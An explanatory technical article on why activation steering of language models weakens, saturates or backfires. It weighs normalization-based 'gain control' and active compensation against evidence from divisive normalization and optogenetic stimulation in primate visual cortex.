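# Internal gain control as a reason activation steering weakens or backfires

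## Activation steering and the gain control hypothesis

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or changing the prompt. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally. The text then tends to show more of whatever the vector represents, such as cheerfulness, formality or refusal. The method takes little compute and little data, but it is unreliable. The effect may be weaker than expected, stop growing as the vector is scaled up, or be the opposite of what was intended, and steering may also ruin the text.

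Internal gain control is one proposed explanation for why activation steering weakens or backfires. Gain is the factor by which a processing stage multiplies its input signal, and gain control lowers this factor when the signal gets large, as automatic volume control does in a radio. Neuroscientists describe a similar process in the brain called divisive normalization, which divides each neuron's response by the pooled activity of its group. The hypothesis is that parts of a language model act on an added steering vector in a comparable way.

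### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta) and run it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately.

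Both parts add their output to the vector rather than replacing it, so a running total builds up from the first layer to the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Layers pass information to one another by writing into it and reading from it, and the stream does no processing of its own. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

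Write h for the residual stream at one token position and N for normalization, an operation that divides a vector by a measure of the vector's own size. One layer then performs two updates in turn:

h → h + Attention(N(h))

h → h + MLP(N(h))

Attention also reads the normalized vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model normalizes h once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more probable.

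The layer reads a normalized copy of the stream h, so its output depends on the direction of h and hardly on its length. The layer then adds this output to the unnormalized h, so an output of a given size changes the direction of a long h less than that of a short one.

Not every transformer follows this pattern. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) compares the "pre-norm" rule above with the older "post-norm" arrangement, in which normalization sits on the main path and rescales the whole stream after each addition. Some newer designs run several residual streams in parallel and mix them at every layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to these designs. The discussion below covers the common case of one stream with pre-norm layers.

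### Adding the vector

Steering inserts one extra step at a chosen layer:

h → h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is a scalar that sets the steering strength. The weights are unchanged, and every later layer runs as usual on the altered stream. The operator also chooses which token positions to steer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) applies the same v at every position of the prompt and mentions steering only the last position as an alternative. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds v at each step of generating the reply.

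The simplest way to compute v needs only two prompts. Turner and colleagues introduced this method, Activation Addition, in 2023, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) describes it in full. The operator runs the model on a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens, records the residual stream at one layer in each run, and subtracts the second record from the first. The operator then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the residual stream when the model answers a user's prompt.

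A single pair of words differs in many ways besides sentiment, and all of them end up in v. The usual remedy is a difference of means. The operator collects a positive set of texts that show the behaviour and a negative set that lack it or show its opposite, records h at the same layer for each text, and averages within each set:

v = (mean of h over the positive set) − (mean of h over the negative set)

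The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, and accidental differences between individual texts shrink as the sets grow. Unintended systematic differences, such as longer sentences in the positive set, remain. Matched pairs reduce this risk. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, build a gender direction from pairs like "He ran home" and "She ran home", with at least 30 pairs for each concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead have a model write 500 responses under an instruction to display a trait, and another 500 either under the opposite instruction or from an empty prompt. They average activations over the tokens of each response, then over responses.

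The value of α means little by itself because steering vectors differ in length. A raw difference of means has whatever length the data give it, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim scale theirs to length 1. The same α can therefore make a much larger change in one study than in another. A fairer comparison divides the length (norm) of αv by the norm of the h it is added to.

### Four ways for steering to disappoint

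Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked "What is machine learning?" and steered with a vector for emoji use. At low strength, the model starts an ordinary definition without emojis. At medium strength, it gives the same definition with emojis between the words. At high strength, it replies with only a row of emojis.

The low-strength reply shows a weak effect, meaning that behaviour moves towards the target less than the operator wanted, or not visibly at all. The high-strength reply is incoherent. The concept fills the reply, so v has clearly had its effect, but the model no longer answers the question.

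An effect that levels off is harder to spot, because you have to compare replies at several strengths to see that the behaviour strengthens as α rises and then stops strengthening. Incoherence can also lower the score in such a comparison. Once the text breaks down, a judge may no longer find the concept in it, even though the pull of v has only increased.

Steering backfires, or has a reversed effect, when it moves behaviour away from the target. Suppose a model flatters the user in 40% of its replies and an operator adds a vector meant to raise that figure. A rise to 42% is a weak effect, and a fall to 30% is a reversal. Telling them apart requires a signed score and a baseline measured without steering. Averages can also hide reversals. If nine prompts gain five points each and a tenth loses twenty, the mean still rises by 2.5 points. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering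 Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a positive average from counterproductive results on particular inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) calls such inputs "anti-steerable".

Fan and colleagues classify replies as under-steered, successful or over-steered. These classes suit their purpose of finding a workable α, but they are too coarse for a question about mechanisms. A reply that moved away from the concept would count as under-steered along with one that did not move at all, even though the two need different explanations.

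### The hypothesis

During training, a layer receives only activations produced by earlier layers, and their sizes fall within a certain range. According to the gain control hypothesis, a model fitted to this range contains operations that rescale or offset disturbances, and these operations account for much of the shortfall when steering underperforms.

The closest published idea to the gain control hypothesis is "outlier-driven rescaling". In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that a few extremely large values inside a transformer work with its normalization steps to set the scale of everything else. They study ordinary training and inference, without steering vectors. No published study appears to have tested the whole gain control hypothesis for steering, so the case for it has to draw on research into its separate parts.

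As stated above, the hypothesis is loose enough to fit almost any result. A testable version must specify where the effect is lost. Later layers must receive less of v than they would if the gain and their own outputs had stayed as they were without steering. The loss must be large enough to matter for behaviour at the steering strengths people use, and disabling the suspected operation must restore the lost effect. If v reaches the last layers undiminished and behaviour still barely changes, gain control is the wrong explanation for that case.

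### Fixed rescaling and active compensation

Two quite different processes could produce the loss. To see where each one acts, follow the stream after the addition. At any later layer it equals

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything that the layers in between have written. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this split in their analysis. Without steering, the stream at the same place would be h + R(0), so the two runs differ by αv plus the change in R. That change is rarely zero. As *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains, the MLP and the normalization are both non-linear, and attention draws on other positions, so every contribution after the point of injection can change.

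Fixed rescaling happens when the next layer reads the stream. The stream still contains αv in full, but adding αv has made the sum longer, so normalization divides it by a larger number and the layer receives a smaller version of everything in it, including the prompt's own content. This follows from the normalization formula alone, so it would also happen in a transformer with random weights.

Active compensation happens in R. Later components write something that points against v, so the stream holds less of v than the operator put in. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this in ordinary operation, clearing space by reading what another layer wrote and writing its negative. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple way to express compensation. If a layer responds to a small disturbance Δ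 with an extra output λΔ, the disturbance becomes Δ + λΔ. It passes through unchanged when λ is 0, vanishes when λ is −1, and grows when λ is positive.

Doubling α distinguishes the possibilities. The table gives a hypothetical example in which h has length 10, v has length 1, and the two are orthogonal.

| Process and quantity | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 20 | α = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rescaling: v's part of the stream, after division by its length | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
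| Fixed rescaling: h's part of the same vector | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Proportional compensation (λ = −0.6): amount of v left in the stream | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Compensation with a ceiling of 8: amount of v left | 0 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| Overcorrection (λ = −1.2): amount of v left | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 |

Under fixed rescaling, each doubling of α increases v's share of the stream by a smaller factor than the one before, while the prompt's share keeps falling. This would naturally produce an effect that levels off and then gives way to incoherent text. It does not explain a weak effect at low strength well. With α at 1 in the same example, the stream grows from 10 to about 10.05, so the divisor changes by only half a percent, which is too little to hide the effect. Dividing by a positive number also cannot reverse the direction of v's part of the stream, so a reversal needs some further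 cause.

Proportional compensation weakens steering at every strength, but doubling α still doubles the remaining effect. The model would only seem less sensitive to steering, and a larger α would make up for it. If compensation instead has a ceiling, steering has no effect until it exceeds that ceiling, after which doubling α more than doubles the effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest something similar, writing that steering may have to exceed a correction capacity before it takes effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use the term "activation plateau" for a related pattern, in which later layers hardly respond to a disturbance until it passes a threshold. Compensation must have some ceiling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes, because later layers receive only normalized input, and a bounded output cannot keep cancelling an addition that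 keeps growing.

Overcorrection, with λ below −1, is the only row in which the sign flips. Gain control would then itself make steering backfire, but a vector that pointed the wrong way from the start would look the same from outside.

In a real model, compensation and normalization overlap, because normalization divides whatever compensation leaves in the stream. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracks three quantities across layers that help distinguish them: the cosine similarity between the streams with and without the injected vector, the ratio of their lengths, and the projection of their difference onto v. The projection is the most informative, because if it shrinks from layer to layer, some component is writing in the direction opposite to v. The cosine can drift back towards 1 even when nothing has corrected v, because later layers keep adding their normal outputs and αv becomes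 a smaller fraction of a longer stream. That loss should be classed with fixed rescaling.

An experimenter can also intervene by holding the divisor at the value it had without steering. Whatever part of the weakness then disappears was due to rescaling. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead rotate h towards the chosen direction while keeping its length constant, which leaves the next divisor almost unchanged.

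Compensation can also happen across tokens, not just within one token's pass through the layers. Each token a model generates depends on the earlier ones, so a later token can undo what an earlier one began. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, coined the term "endogenous steering resistance" for a model's return to the topic mid-reply while the steering vector is still active. Measuring the residual stream at a single position could miss this.

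The main alternatives to gain control are problems with v itself. Braun argues that a single straight direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that a vector for one concept can disturb others entangled with it. An operator can check for these problems by swapping in a different v with the same length and the same angle to h. The immediate change in the divisor is then about the same, so if the new vector works where the old one failed, fixed rescaling was not the obstacle. The test is less able to rule out active compensation, because λ may differ between directions.

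## Divisive normalization in the brain

The gain control hypothesis takes its central operation, divisive normalization, from research on vision. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, a neuron's response levels off as an image gets stronger, and a second image can lower the response to the first. Neurons in V1 therefore do not simply add up their inputs. David Heeger developed the normalization model in the early 1990s to explain these effects, and later refined it with Matteo Carandini and J. Anthony Movshon. Neuroscientists have since applied the model to smell, hearing, attention and choices between rewards.

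### The normalization equation

The model gives the response of neuron j as

Rⱼ = γ Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

Dⱼ is the driving input to neuron j, which is large when the image matches the neuron's preferred stimulus, such as a vertical edge in one part of the visual field. The exponent n makes strong inputs count disproportionately, and in V1 it averages about 2. The sum runs over the normalization pool, a large group of neurons with many different preferred stimuli, usually including neuron j. γ sets the highest response the neuron can reach.

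The constant σ keeps the denominator above zero and sets how large the pooled input must be before it noticeably reduces responses. While the pooled input is far below σⁿ, the denominator hardly changes and each neuron's response follows its own input. When the pooled input is far above σⁿ, the constant becomes negligible and the response depends only on the neuron's share of the total.

Experimenters usually test the model with gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bars. A grating's contrast c is the difference in brightness between its bars, as a percentage of the largest possible difference. Higher contrast raises both the neuron's own input and the pooled input, so for a single grating the equation becomes R = γcⁿ / (σⁿ + cⁿ). The table uses made-up but plausible values of n = 2, σ = 20% contrast, and γ = 50 spikes per second for a grating at the neuron's preferred angle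 or 10 for a tilted one.

| Response in spikes per second | c = 5% | c = 10% | c = 20% | c = 40% | c = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred grating alone | 2.9 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 47 |
| Tilted grating alone | 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9.4 |
| Preferred grating plus a crosswise grating at 40% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 22 | 38 |

With the preferred grating alone, going from 10% to 20% contrast adds 15 spikes per second, while going from 40% to 80% adds only 7, an effect called contrast saturation. The tilted grating never drives the neuron above 10 spikes per second, yet the response to it levels off at the same contrasts. Real V1 neurons behave this way, so saturation cannot just come from neurons reaching their maximum firing rate.

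The last row shows cross-orientation suppression. A grating at right angles to the preferred one does not drive this neuron, but it does drive others in the pool, so it adds only to the denominator. Adding this grating reduces the response to a preferred grating by 76% when the preferred grating is at 10% contrast, but by only 19% when it is at 80%. The effect is the same as raising σ from 20% to about 45%.

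A second grating that drives the neuron weakly is a more interesting case. With n set to 1 for simplicity, the response to two gratings is

R = γ (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂) / (σ + c₁ + c₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are how well each grating drives the neuron. Let w₁ be 1 and w₂ be 0.2, and keep γ and σ as before. Grating 2 at 40% contrast, shown alone, produces about 7 spikes per second. Grating 1 at 80% produces 40. Shown together they produce 31, so grating 2 excites the neuron by itself and suppresses it in company. Adding grating 2 always moves the response towards γw₂, here 10 spikes per second. If the neuron was firing below that rate, its firing goes up, and if it was firing above, its firing goes down. Grating 2's own contribution never turns negative. The response falls because grating 1 loses more to the larger denominator than grating 2 adds to the numerator.

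### Driving neurons directly with light

Optogenetics is the closest biological counterpart to activation steering. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein, called an opsin, into neurons, which then fire when an experimenter shines light on them. Like a steering vector, this adds activity partway through the system without a matching external input, and the experimenter controls its strength. The light usually reaches every opsin-carrying neuron in a patch of tissue, whatever stimulus each one responds to most, so the effect is more like adding an arbitrary vector than one for a specific concept.

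Nassi, Avery and colleagues (2015), in *Optogenetic Activation of Normalization in Alert Macaque Visual Cortex*, used this method in two macaques. In a patch of V1, they put an opsin into excitatory neurons, which make the cells they connect to more likely to fire, and avoided inhibitory neurons, which have the opposite effect. While the monkeys looked at a plain grey screen, they shone a laser on the patch in 200-millisecond pulses and recorded from 249 units (single neurons, or small clusters that the electrode could not separate). The light raised the firing rate of 137 units and lowered it in 23. Since this opsin can only excite, and almost no inhibitory cells carried it, the excited cells probably caused the decreases by activating inhibitory neurons. The true number of suppressed units may be higher, because many V1 neurons fire so rarely at rest that a decrease is hard to detect.

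The team then combined the light with gratings of different contrasts. If the two inputs added, the response to both would equal the sum of the separate responses. Across 93 units, the combined response was a median of 0.67 times that sum. It stayed below the sum even when both separate responses were well under the neuron's maximum, which is evidence against a simple ceiling on the response. Of 64 units that the light alone excited, 11 responded less to a grating when the light was on.

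To model these results, Nassi and colleagues treated the light as a second stimulus with two separate effects:

R = Rₘ (R₀ + cⁿ + lᵐE) / (σ + cⁿ + lᵐS)

Here l is the light's intensity, E is how strongly it drives the neuron, S is how strongly it adds to the suppression, R₀ reflects activity at rest, and Rₘ sets the scale. As with the two gratings, the light moves the response towards a fixed value, in this case RₘE/S. A neuron with a low E/S is therefore excited at low contrast, when it is hardly firing, and suppressed at high contrast, as some units were. The model explained 82% of the variance on average, but this is less impressive given that the equation has seven adjustable parameters for 24 combinations of contrast and intensity. It is more informative that the model fitted better than one in which light adds or subtracts a constant amount.

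Sato and colleagues (2014) had already tested the idea of a shared denominator more strictly in mouse V1. At some recording sites, light increased activity at low contrast and reduced it at high contrast, while at others it only reduced activity. A model with the same denominator for both groups fitted the data. The model only had to vary how strongly the light drove each site, and this drive was zero at the sites where light only reduced activity.

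Chen, Benvenuti and colleagues (2022), in *Similar neural and perceptual masking effects of low-power optogenetic stimulation*, also measured the effect on perception. Two macaques reported whether a small white spot had appeared. In some blocks, light stimulated V1 on every trial, but the reward depended only on the spot, so the monkeys had good reason to ignore the light. A fluorescent indicator tracked the combined activity of many neurons. The light was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the experiments by Nassi and colleagues, so tissue heating is a less likely explanation.

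For each of five spot contrasts, the team subtracted the response to light alone from the response to light and spot together to measure the visual signal that remained. In one experiment, light alone produced about the same response as a spot at 50% contrast, and it reduced the visual signal by 50.4% on average. Six weeks later, the same light power in the same monkey produced a response about three times as large as the spot's, probably because the neurons now carried more opsin, and the visual signal almost disappeared. The monkey needed 35% more contrast to detect the spot in the first experiment and 64% more in the second. In the other monkey, even the weakest light nearly abolished the visual signal. The effect on detection was much smaller when the spot appeared slightly to one side, where neighbouring neurons without the opsin responded to it, so the light was not merely distracting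 the monkeys.

These results resemble over-steering more than weak steering, because the inserted signal came through strongly while the signal from the image shrank. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that the light had pushed some neurons to their physiological limit, which would also make the responses sublinear. The monkeys still detected brighter spots when the imaging showed no visual signal, so some of the signal must have survived where the camera could not pick it up.

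In other experiments, the effect of stimulation was much closer to plain addition. Andrei, Pojoga and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception*, used light to stimulate V1 while two monkeys looked for very faint gratings on a dark screen. The light raised firing rates by about the same amount at every contrast. It improved detection of the two faintest gratings by about 8 to 10 percentage points when the grating's angle was within 45 degrees of the one the stimulated neurons responded to most strongly, and made no difference at other angles. *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* reports that in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that responds to objects, light increased firing about equally with and without an image on the screen.

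Normalization could account for the V1 result if faint gratings on a dark screen keep the pooled input well below σ, because the denominator would then barely change and the inputs would nearly add. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the disagreement to the very different levels of cortical activity in the two studies. This explanation came after the fact, though, and a firmer test would vary the background brightness within one experiment and look for a change from addition to suppression. The inferotemporal result is harder to explain this way, because the images were ordinary pictures of objects.

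### Which circuits do the dividing

The normalization equation describes how responses depend on inputs, but it doesn't specify the circuit that produces them. In shunting inhibition, inhibitory synapses open channels in a neuron's membrane, so more of the incoming current leaks out and the same input changes the neuron's voltage less. Synaptic depression requires no inhibition, because connections that have just been active transmit less for a while. Nassi and colleagues list both as candidates but note that they can't distinguish between them using recordings made outside the cells.

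Drug experiments suggest that the mechanism of normalization varies. Blocking inhibition in the fruit fly's smell system greatly weakens the suppression of one odour by another. In mammalian V1, blocking the main type of inhibitory receptor leaves contrast saturation and cross-orientation suppression intact. Some of the suppression in V1 neurons may also come from the retina and thalamus, which process the image first and have their own gain control. Light applied directly to V1 bypasses both, so the sublinear responses in the macaque experiments suggest that V1 contributes too.

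Avery, Nassi and Reynolds (2018), in *Inferring neural circuit properties from optogenetic stimulation*, simulated the macaque results with 1,000 excitatory neurons, 200 of which carried the opsin, and 250 inhibitory neurons. Strong feedback from the inhibitory neurons was enough to make the light excite some neurons and suppress others. Of the 160 macaque units that responded to the light, 39% fell below their resting rate just after it went off. In the simulation, 52% of the responding neurons did so when synapses took 100 to 200 milliseconds to settle, but only 19% did when synapses took 5 to 10 milliseconds, because inhibition that builds up slowly outlasts the excitation that caused it. Fast synapses better matched how quickly neurons responded when the light came on, so the real circuit probably has both kinds.

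*Mechanisms underlying reshuffling of visual responses by optogenetic stimulation* (Sanzeni, Palmigiano and colleagues, 2023) gives a different account. In mice and monkeys, light greatly increased the firing of some V1 neurons and decreased that of others, but hardly altered the distribution of firing rates across the population. Sanzeni and colleagues reproduced this in randomly connected networks in which strong inhibitory feedback cancels the average increase caused by the light. This is closer to active compensation than to rescaling, because other cells respond to the disturbance and offset part of it. The feedback cancels only the average increase, so each neuron keeps its own deviation from that average and the pattern of activity still changes.

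Gain can also fall without any extra suppression. Neurons in the cortex excite one another, and this recurrent excitation amplifies incoming signals. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* attributes normalization to this process, which amplifies weak inputs more than strong ones. The response to a strong input is therefore smaller relative to the input's strength.

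### Inhibition that learns to normalize

Artificial networks usually normalize by formula. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a network could instead learn to normalize using separate inhibitory units, as the brain might. The networks classified small pictures of clothing whose brightness varied at random. The formula to be replaced, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Adding it to the networks improved accuracy, especially when brightness varied widely.

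The learned version had two inhibitory populations at each layer. One subtracted from the excitatory units' input and the other divided it:

z = (excitatory input − subtractive inhibition) / √(divisive inhibition)

The excitatory connections were trained only to classify the pictures, and the inhibitory connections only to keep the layer's mean activity near 0 and its mean square near 1, with a penalty that grew with the distance from those values. The inhibitory units kept the activity close to these targets, but subtraction without division matched them less closely.

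The networks still classified less accurately than those with the formula. Their activity was very similar, but their weights changed differently during training. The formula also normalizes the error signals that travel backwards through the network to adjust its weights. Eyono and colleagues therefore applied the same correction to the error signals in the learned version, and accuracy recovered. Subtracting the mean was enough to get nearly all of the benefit, while rescaling the signals did little.

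This was a small network on a simple task, but the result suggests that a normalization step can be useful because of its effect on training. If the same holds for large language models, the rescaling of a steering vector is a side effect of a step that helps with training.

The learned version would also react differently to an injected vector. Its inhibitory units receive only the previous layer's activity and use it to predict how much to subtract and divide. If a vector were added directly to a layer's excitatory input, inhibition would not start to act on it until the next layer. Even then, the units would predict the divisor from what they learned on ordinary pictures, so an unusual input could lead them to divide by too much or too little. A formula avoids both problems because it computes the divisor from the values it divides. These differences follow from the equations but remain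 untested, because Eyono and colleagues tested changes in brightness and did not inject vectors.

### How far the analogy with transformers goes

The analogy is exact in one respect, which is the shared denominator. RMSNorm, the form of normalization in many current language models, divides every coordinate by the same measure of the stream's size. Attention weights share a denominator as well. For a steering vector v of length 1 at right angles to the stream h, v's share of the squared length after normalization is

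α² / (‖h‖² + α²)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This is the equation for contrast saturation with n = 2, and the length of the original stream takes the place of σ. With ‖h‖ = 10, as in the earlier example of fixed rescaling, the share at α = 5, 10, 20 and 40 is 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.94. The preferred grating in the table above reaches the same fractions of its maximum at contrasts of 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%.

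The case of the weakly driving grating also applies to steering. Suppose a later component reads the normalized stream along a direction u, and h has length 10 with a component of 8 along u, giving a reading of 0.8. If we add a vector v of length 10, at right angles to h and with a component of 1 along u, the stream's component along u rises from 8 to 9, but its length rises to about 14.1, so the reading falls to 0.64. Division leaves the sign of v's own contribution unchanged, but adding v can still lower the reading when the prompt already expresses a feature strongly and v adds only a little of it.

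σ plays different roles in the two systems. For a V1 neuron, it is a property of the circuit, and weak inputs can stay well below it. Normalization layers also contain a constant, but it is tiny and only prevents division by zero (Eyono and colleagues set it to 0.00001 in their version). A small steering vector is nearly immune to rescaling because of the size of the stream it joins, which can differ between layers and tokens.

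The pool is also more uniform in a transformer, where every coordinate contributes to the divisor by the same rule. Neurons in V1 do not share a single pool. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* describes normalization that differs between neurons in spatial scale, tuning and timing. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a model to macaque neurons' responses to natural images, and the pool it learned gave more weight to some orientations than to others. Some stimuli therefore suppress a given neuron more than others of equal strength. In a transformer, two vectors with the same length and the same angle to h change the divisor equally, regardless of what they represent.

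Cortical inhibition also differs from a normalization layer in its timing. Inhibition takes milliseconds to build up, feeds back on the cells that triggered it, and can persist after the light goes off. A normalization layer divides once, using only its current input, and stores nothing from earlier divisions. If a steered model changes course halfway through a reply, the division itself cannot be the cause, because it is the same calculation at every token. The cause must be in what the model reads from the earlier tokens or in what its other components write.

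Finally, a transformer has no inhibitory cells. When light suppresses a neuron in V1, other cells have usually helped suppress it, even though a fixed formula describes the outcome well. In the cortex, the same inhibitory cells may be responsible for both fixed rescaling and active compensation, whereas in a transformer the two happen in separate parts of the model. The biological experiments therefore cannot show which of them a steered language model undergoes.

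## What normalization layers do to an added vector

In a pre-norm transformer, a steering vector v goes through a division each time a later component reads the stream. The older form of this operation is LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − m) / √(Var(x) + ε) + b

Here x is the residual stream at one token position, m is the mean of its coordinates, and Var(x) is their variance. The learned vectors g and b have one entry per coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

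RMSNorm leaves out m and b:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / r, where r = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d + ε)

Here d is the number of coordinates in x, and r is their root mean square, a measure of a coordinate's typical size. Ignoring ε, r equals the length of x divided by √d, so a stream with 4,096 coordinates and length 100 has an r of about 1.56. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, uses LayerNorm.

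If part of v adds the same amount to every coordinate, the subtraction in LayerNorm removes that part, so no component receives it, whereas RMSNorm keeps it. Otherwise the two operations affect an added vector in the same way, so the rest of this section uses the simpler RMSNorm.

### Small additions

Suppose all the weights in g are 1 and an operator adds a small vector δ to x. The numerator gains δ, but r may change as well. To first order, the output changes by

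δ / r − x (x·δ) / (d r³)

The first term is δ on the scale of the output, and the second corrects for the change in r. If δ points along x, the terms cancel: a stream that is 10% longer has an r that is 10% larger, and the output stays the same. If δ is perpendicular to x, then x·δ is zero and only the first term remains. The derivative of RMSNorm combines both cases:

J = (I − x̂x̂ᵀ) / r

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and the matrix I − x̂x̂ᵀ removes a vector's component along x. *Transforming Rank* (2026) describes this as a scaled projection.

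A small perpendicular vector keeps its size relative to the prompt's own content, because the layer divides both by the same number, r. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. Steering vectors are not random, though, so an operator should measure the angle between the steering vector v and the stream.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed the derivative of each part of a trained language model. Attention and the MLP made small disturbances grow, while normalization and the residual connections counteracted the growth. This resembles gain control, although dividing by an r above 1 shrinks everything in the stream, including the prompt's content. Only removing the parallel part treats the disturbance differently from the rest.

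*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses the derivative to estimate how a steering vector added before an MLP changes the MLP's output. The estimate's error grows with the square of the vector's length, so doubling a small α roughly doubles the effect.

### Larger additions

The first-order formula becomes inaccurate for larger vectors, so we have to calculate the new length directly. Suppose h has length 100, and v has length 1 and is perpendicular to h. We call everything already in h the context. In the table, each part's share is its length divided by the length of the whole, so the squares of the two shares add up to 1.

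| Quantity | α = 10 | α = 50 | α = 100 | α = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the steered stream | 100.5 | 112 | 141 | 316 |
| v's share after normalization | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Context's share after normalization | 0.995 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Ratio of v to context | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Increase in v's share per extra unit of α, relative to the first unit | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

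The vector shows the same diminishing returns as in the earlier example. At α = 300, an extra unit of strength adds only 3% as much as the first unit did. But the ratio of v to the context is exactly what it would be without normalization. Going from 100 to 300 raises v's share by about a third, cuts the context's share by more than half, and triples the ratio. Normalization therefore does not prevent strong steering from shrinking the context's share.

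Whether the share or the ratio matters depends on which component uses the normalized stream. At the end of the model, the final normalization divides all the token scores by the same positive number, which changes the model's confidence but not which token ranks highest. (With LayerNorm, this is only approximately true because b adds a different constant to each token's score.) If an operator steers the last layer and uses greedy decoding (always picking the top token), the final RMSNorm division cannot weaken the effect.

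Absolute sizes matter earlier in the model because many MLP neurons stay nearly inactive until their input passes some level. A prompt feature that reaches the layer at almost full size when α is 10 arrives at a third of its full size when α is 300, and may no longer activate the neurons that depend on it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out what happens to a whole transformer as α grows without limit.

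The table assumes that v is perpendicular to h, but the angle between them matters considerably. If α is 50 and the cosine between v and h is 0.5, the perpendicular part of αv has length 43, and the rest lengthens the stream along h, for a total length of 132. The perpendicular part's share is 0.33. Subtracting αv instead shortens the stream to 87 and raises the share to 0.50. Equal amounts of positive and negative steering therefore have unequal effects, and in the negative case normalization amplifies the added vector.

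The length of h matters just as much. With α at 100, v's share is 0.89 at a token where the stream has length 50, but only 0.45 where it has length 200. Streams also tend to get longer in later layers, so the same α may look weaker there. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by setting the strength as a fraction of the stream's current length:

h → h + α‖h‖v̂

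where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The fraction runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For a perpendicular vector, the top of this range corresponds to α = 100 in the table, where v and the context have equal shares. Studies that apply one raw α at every layer cannot tell a layer that resists steering from one where the stream is simply longer.

### The learned weights

The weights in g can change the balance between v and the context, which division cannot do. With the weights included, the derivative becomes

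J = D(I − x̂x̂ᵀ) / r

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the entries of g. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves an exact version that includes ε.

RMSNorm calculates r before it applies the weights, so small weights on v shrink v without reducing how much it dilutes the context. Suppose v lies entirely in coordinates with a weight of 0.1, and the context lies in coordinates with a weight of 1. At α = 100, v still reduces the context to 0.71, but v itself arrives at only 0.07, a tenth of the intended signal.

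A larger α does not solve this. Restoring the original 1:1 ratio takes α = 1,000, and the layer then receives both v and the context at about 0.10 instead of 0.71, which makes its input far smaller than any it normally gets.

Each normalization layer has its own weights, so a direction that one layer shrinks may pass through the next at full size or larger, while v itself stays unchanged in the stream. This could explain why a vector works poorly at some layers and well at others, but calling it gain control would stretch the term, because the weights act as a fixed filter that is the same for every prompt and every α. Researchers often multiply them into the next matrix, which gives the same result. An operator can check for this filtering with little compute by comparing the lengths of v and h before and after multiplying each by g.

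### Neurons that turn down the gain

Some neurons in trained models normally work by changing the divisor. A neuron's output is its activation multiplied by a fixed list of weights, so forcing the activation up amounts to adding αv. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that doing this to a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 model raised the divisor sharply and spread the probabilities more evenly across tokens, but hardly changed their ranking. Doing the same to a neuron in the previous layer, whose output points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.89), lowered the divisor and made the model's predictions more confident.

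*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains why the token ranking stays the same. These "entropy neurons" write almost entirely in directions that the final matrix shrinks to almost nothing. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The neurons' output lengthens the residual stream vector without favouring any token, so its effect comes almost entirely from the change in gain.

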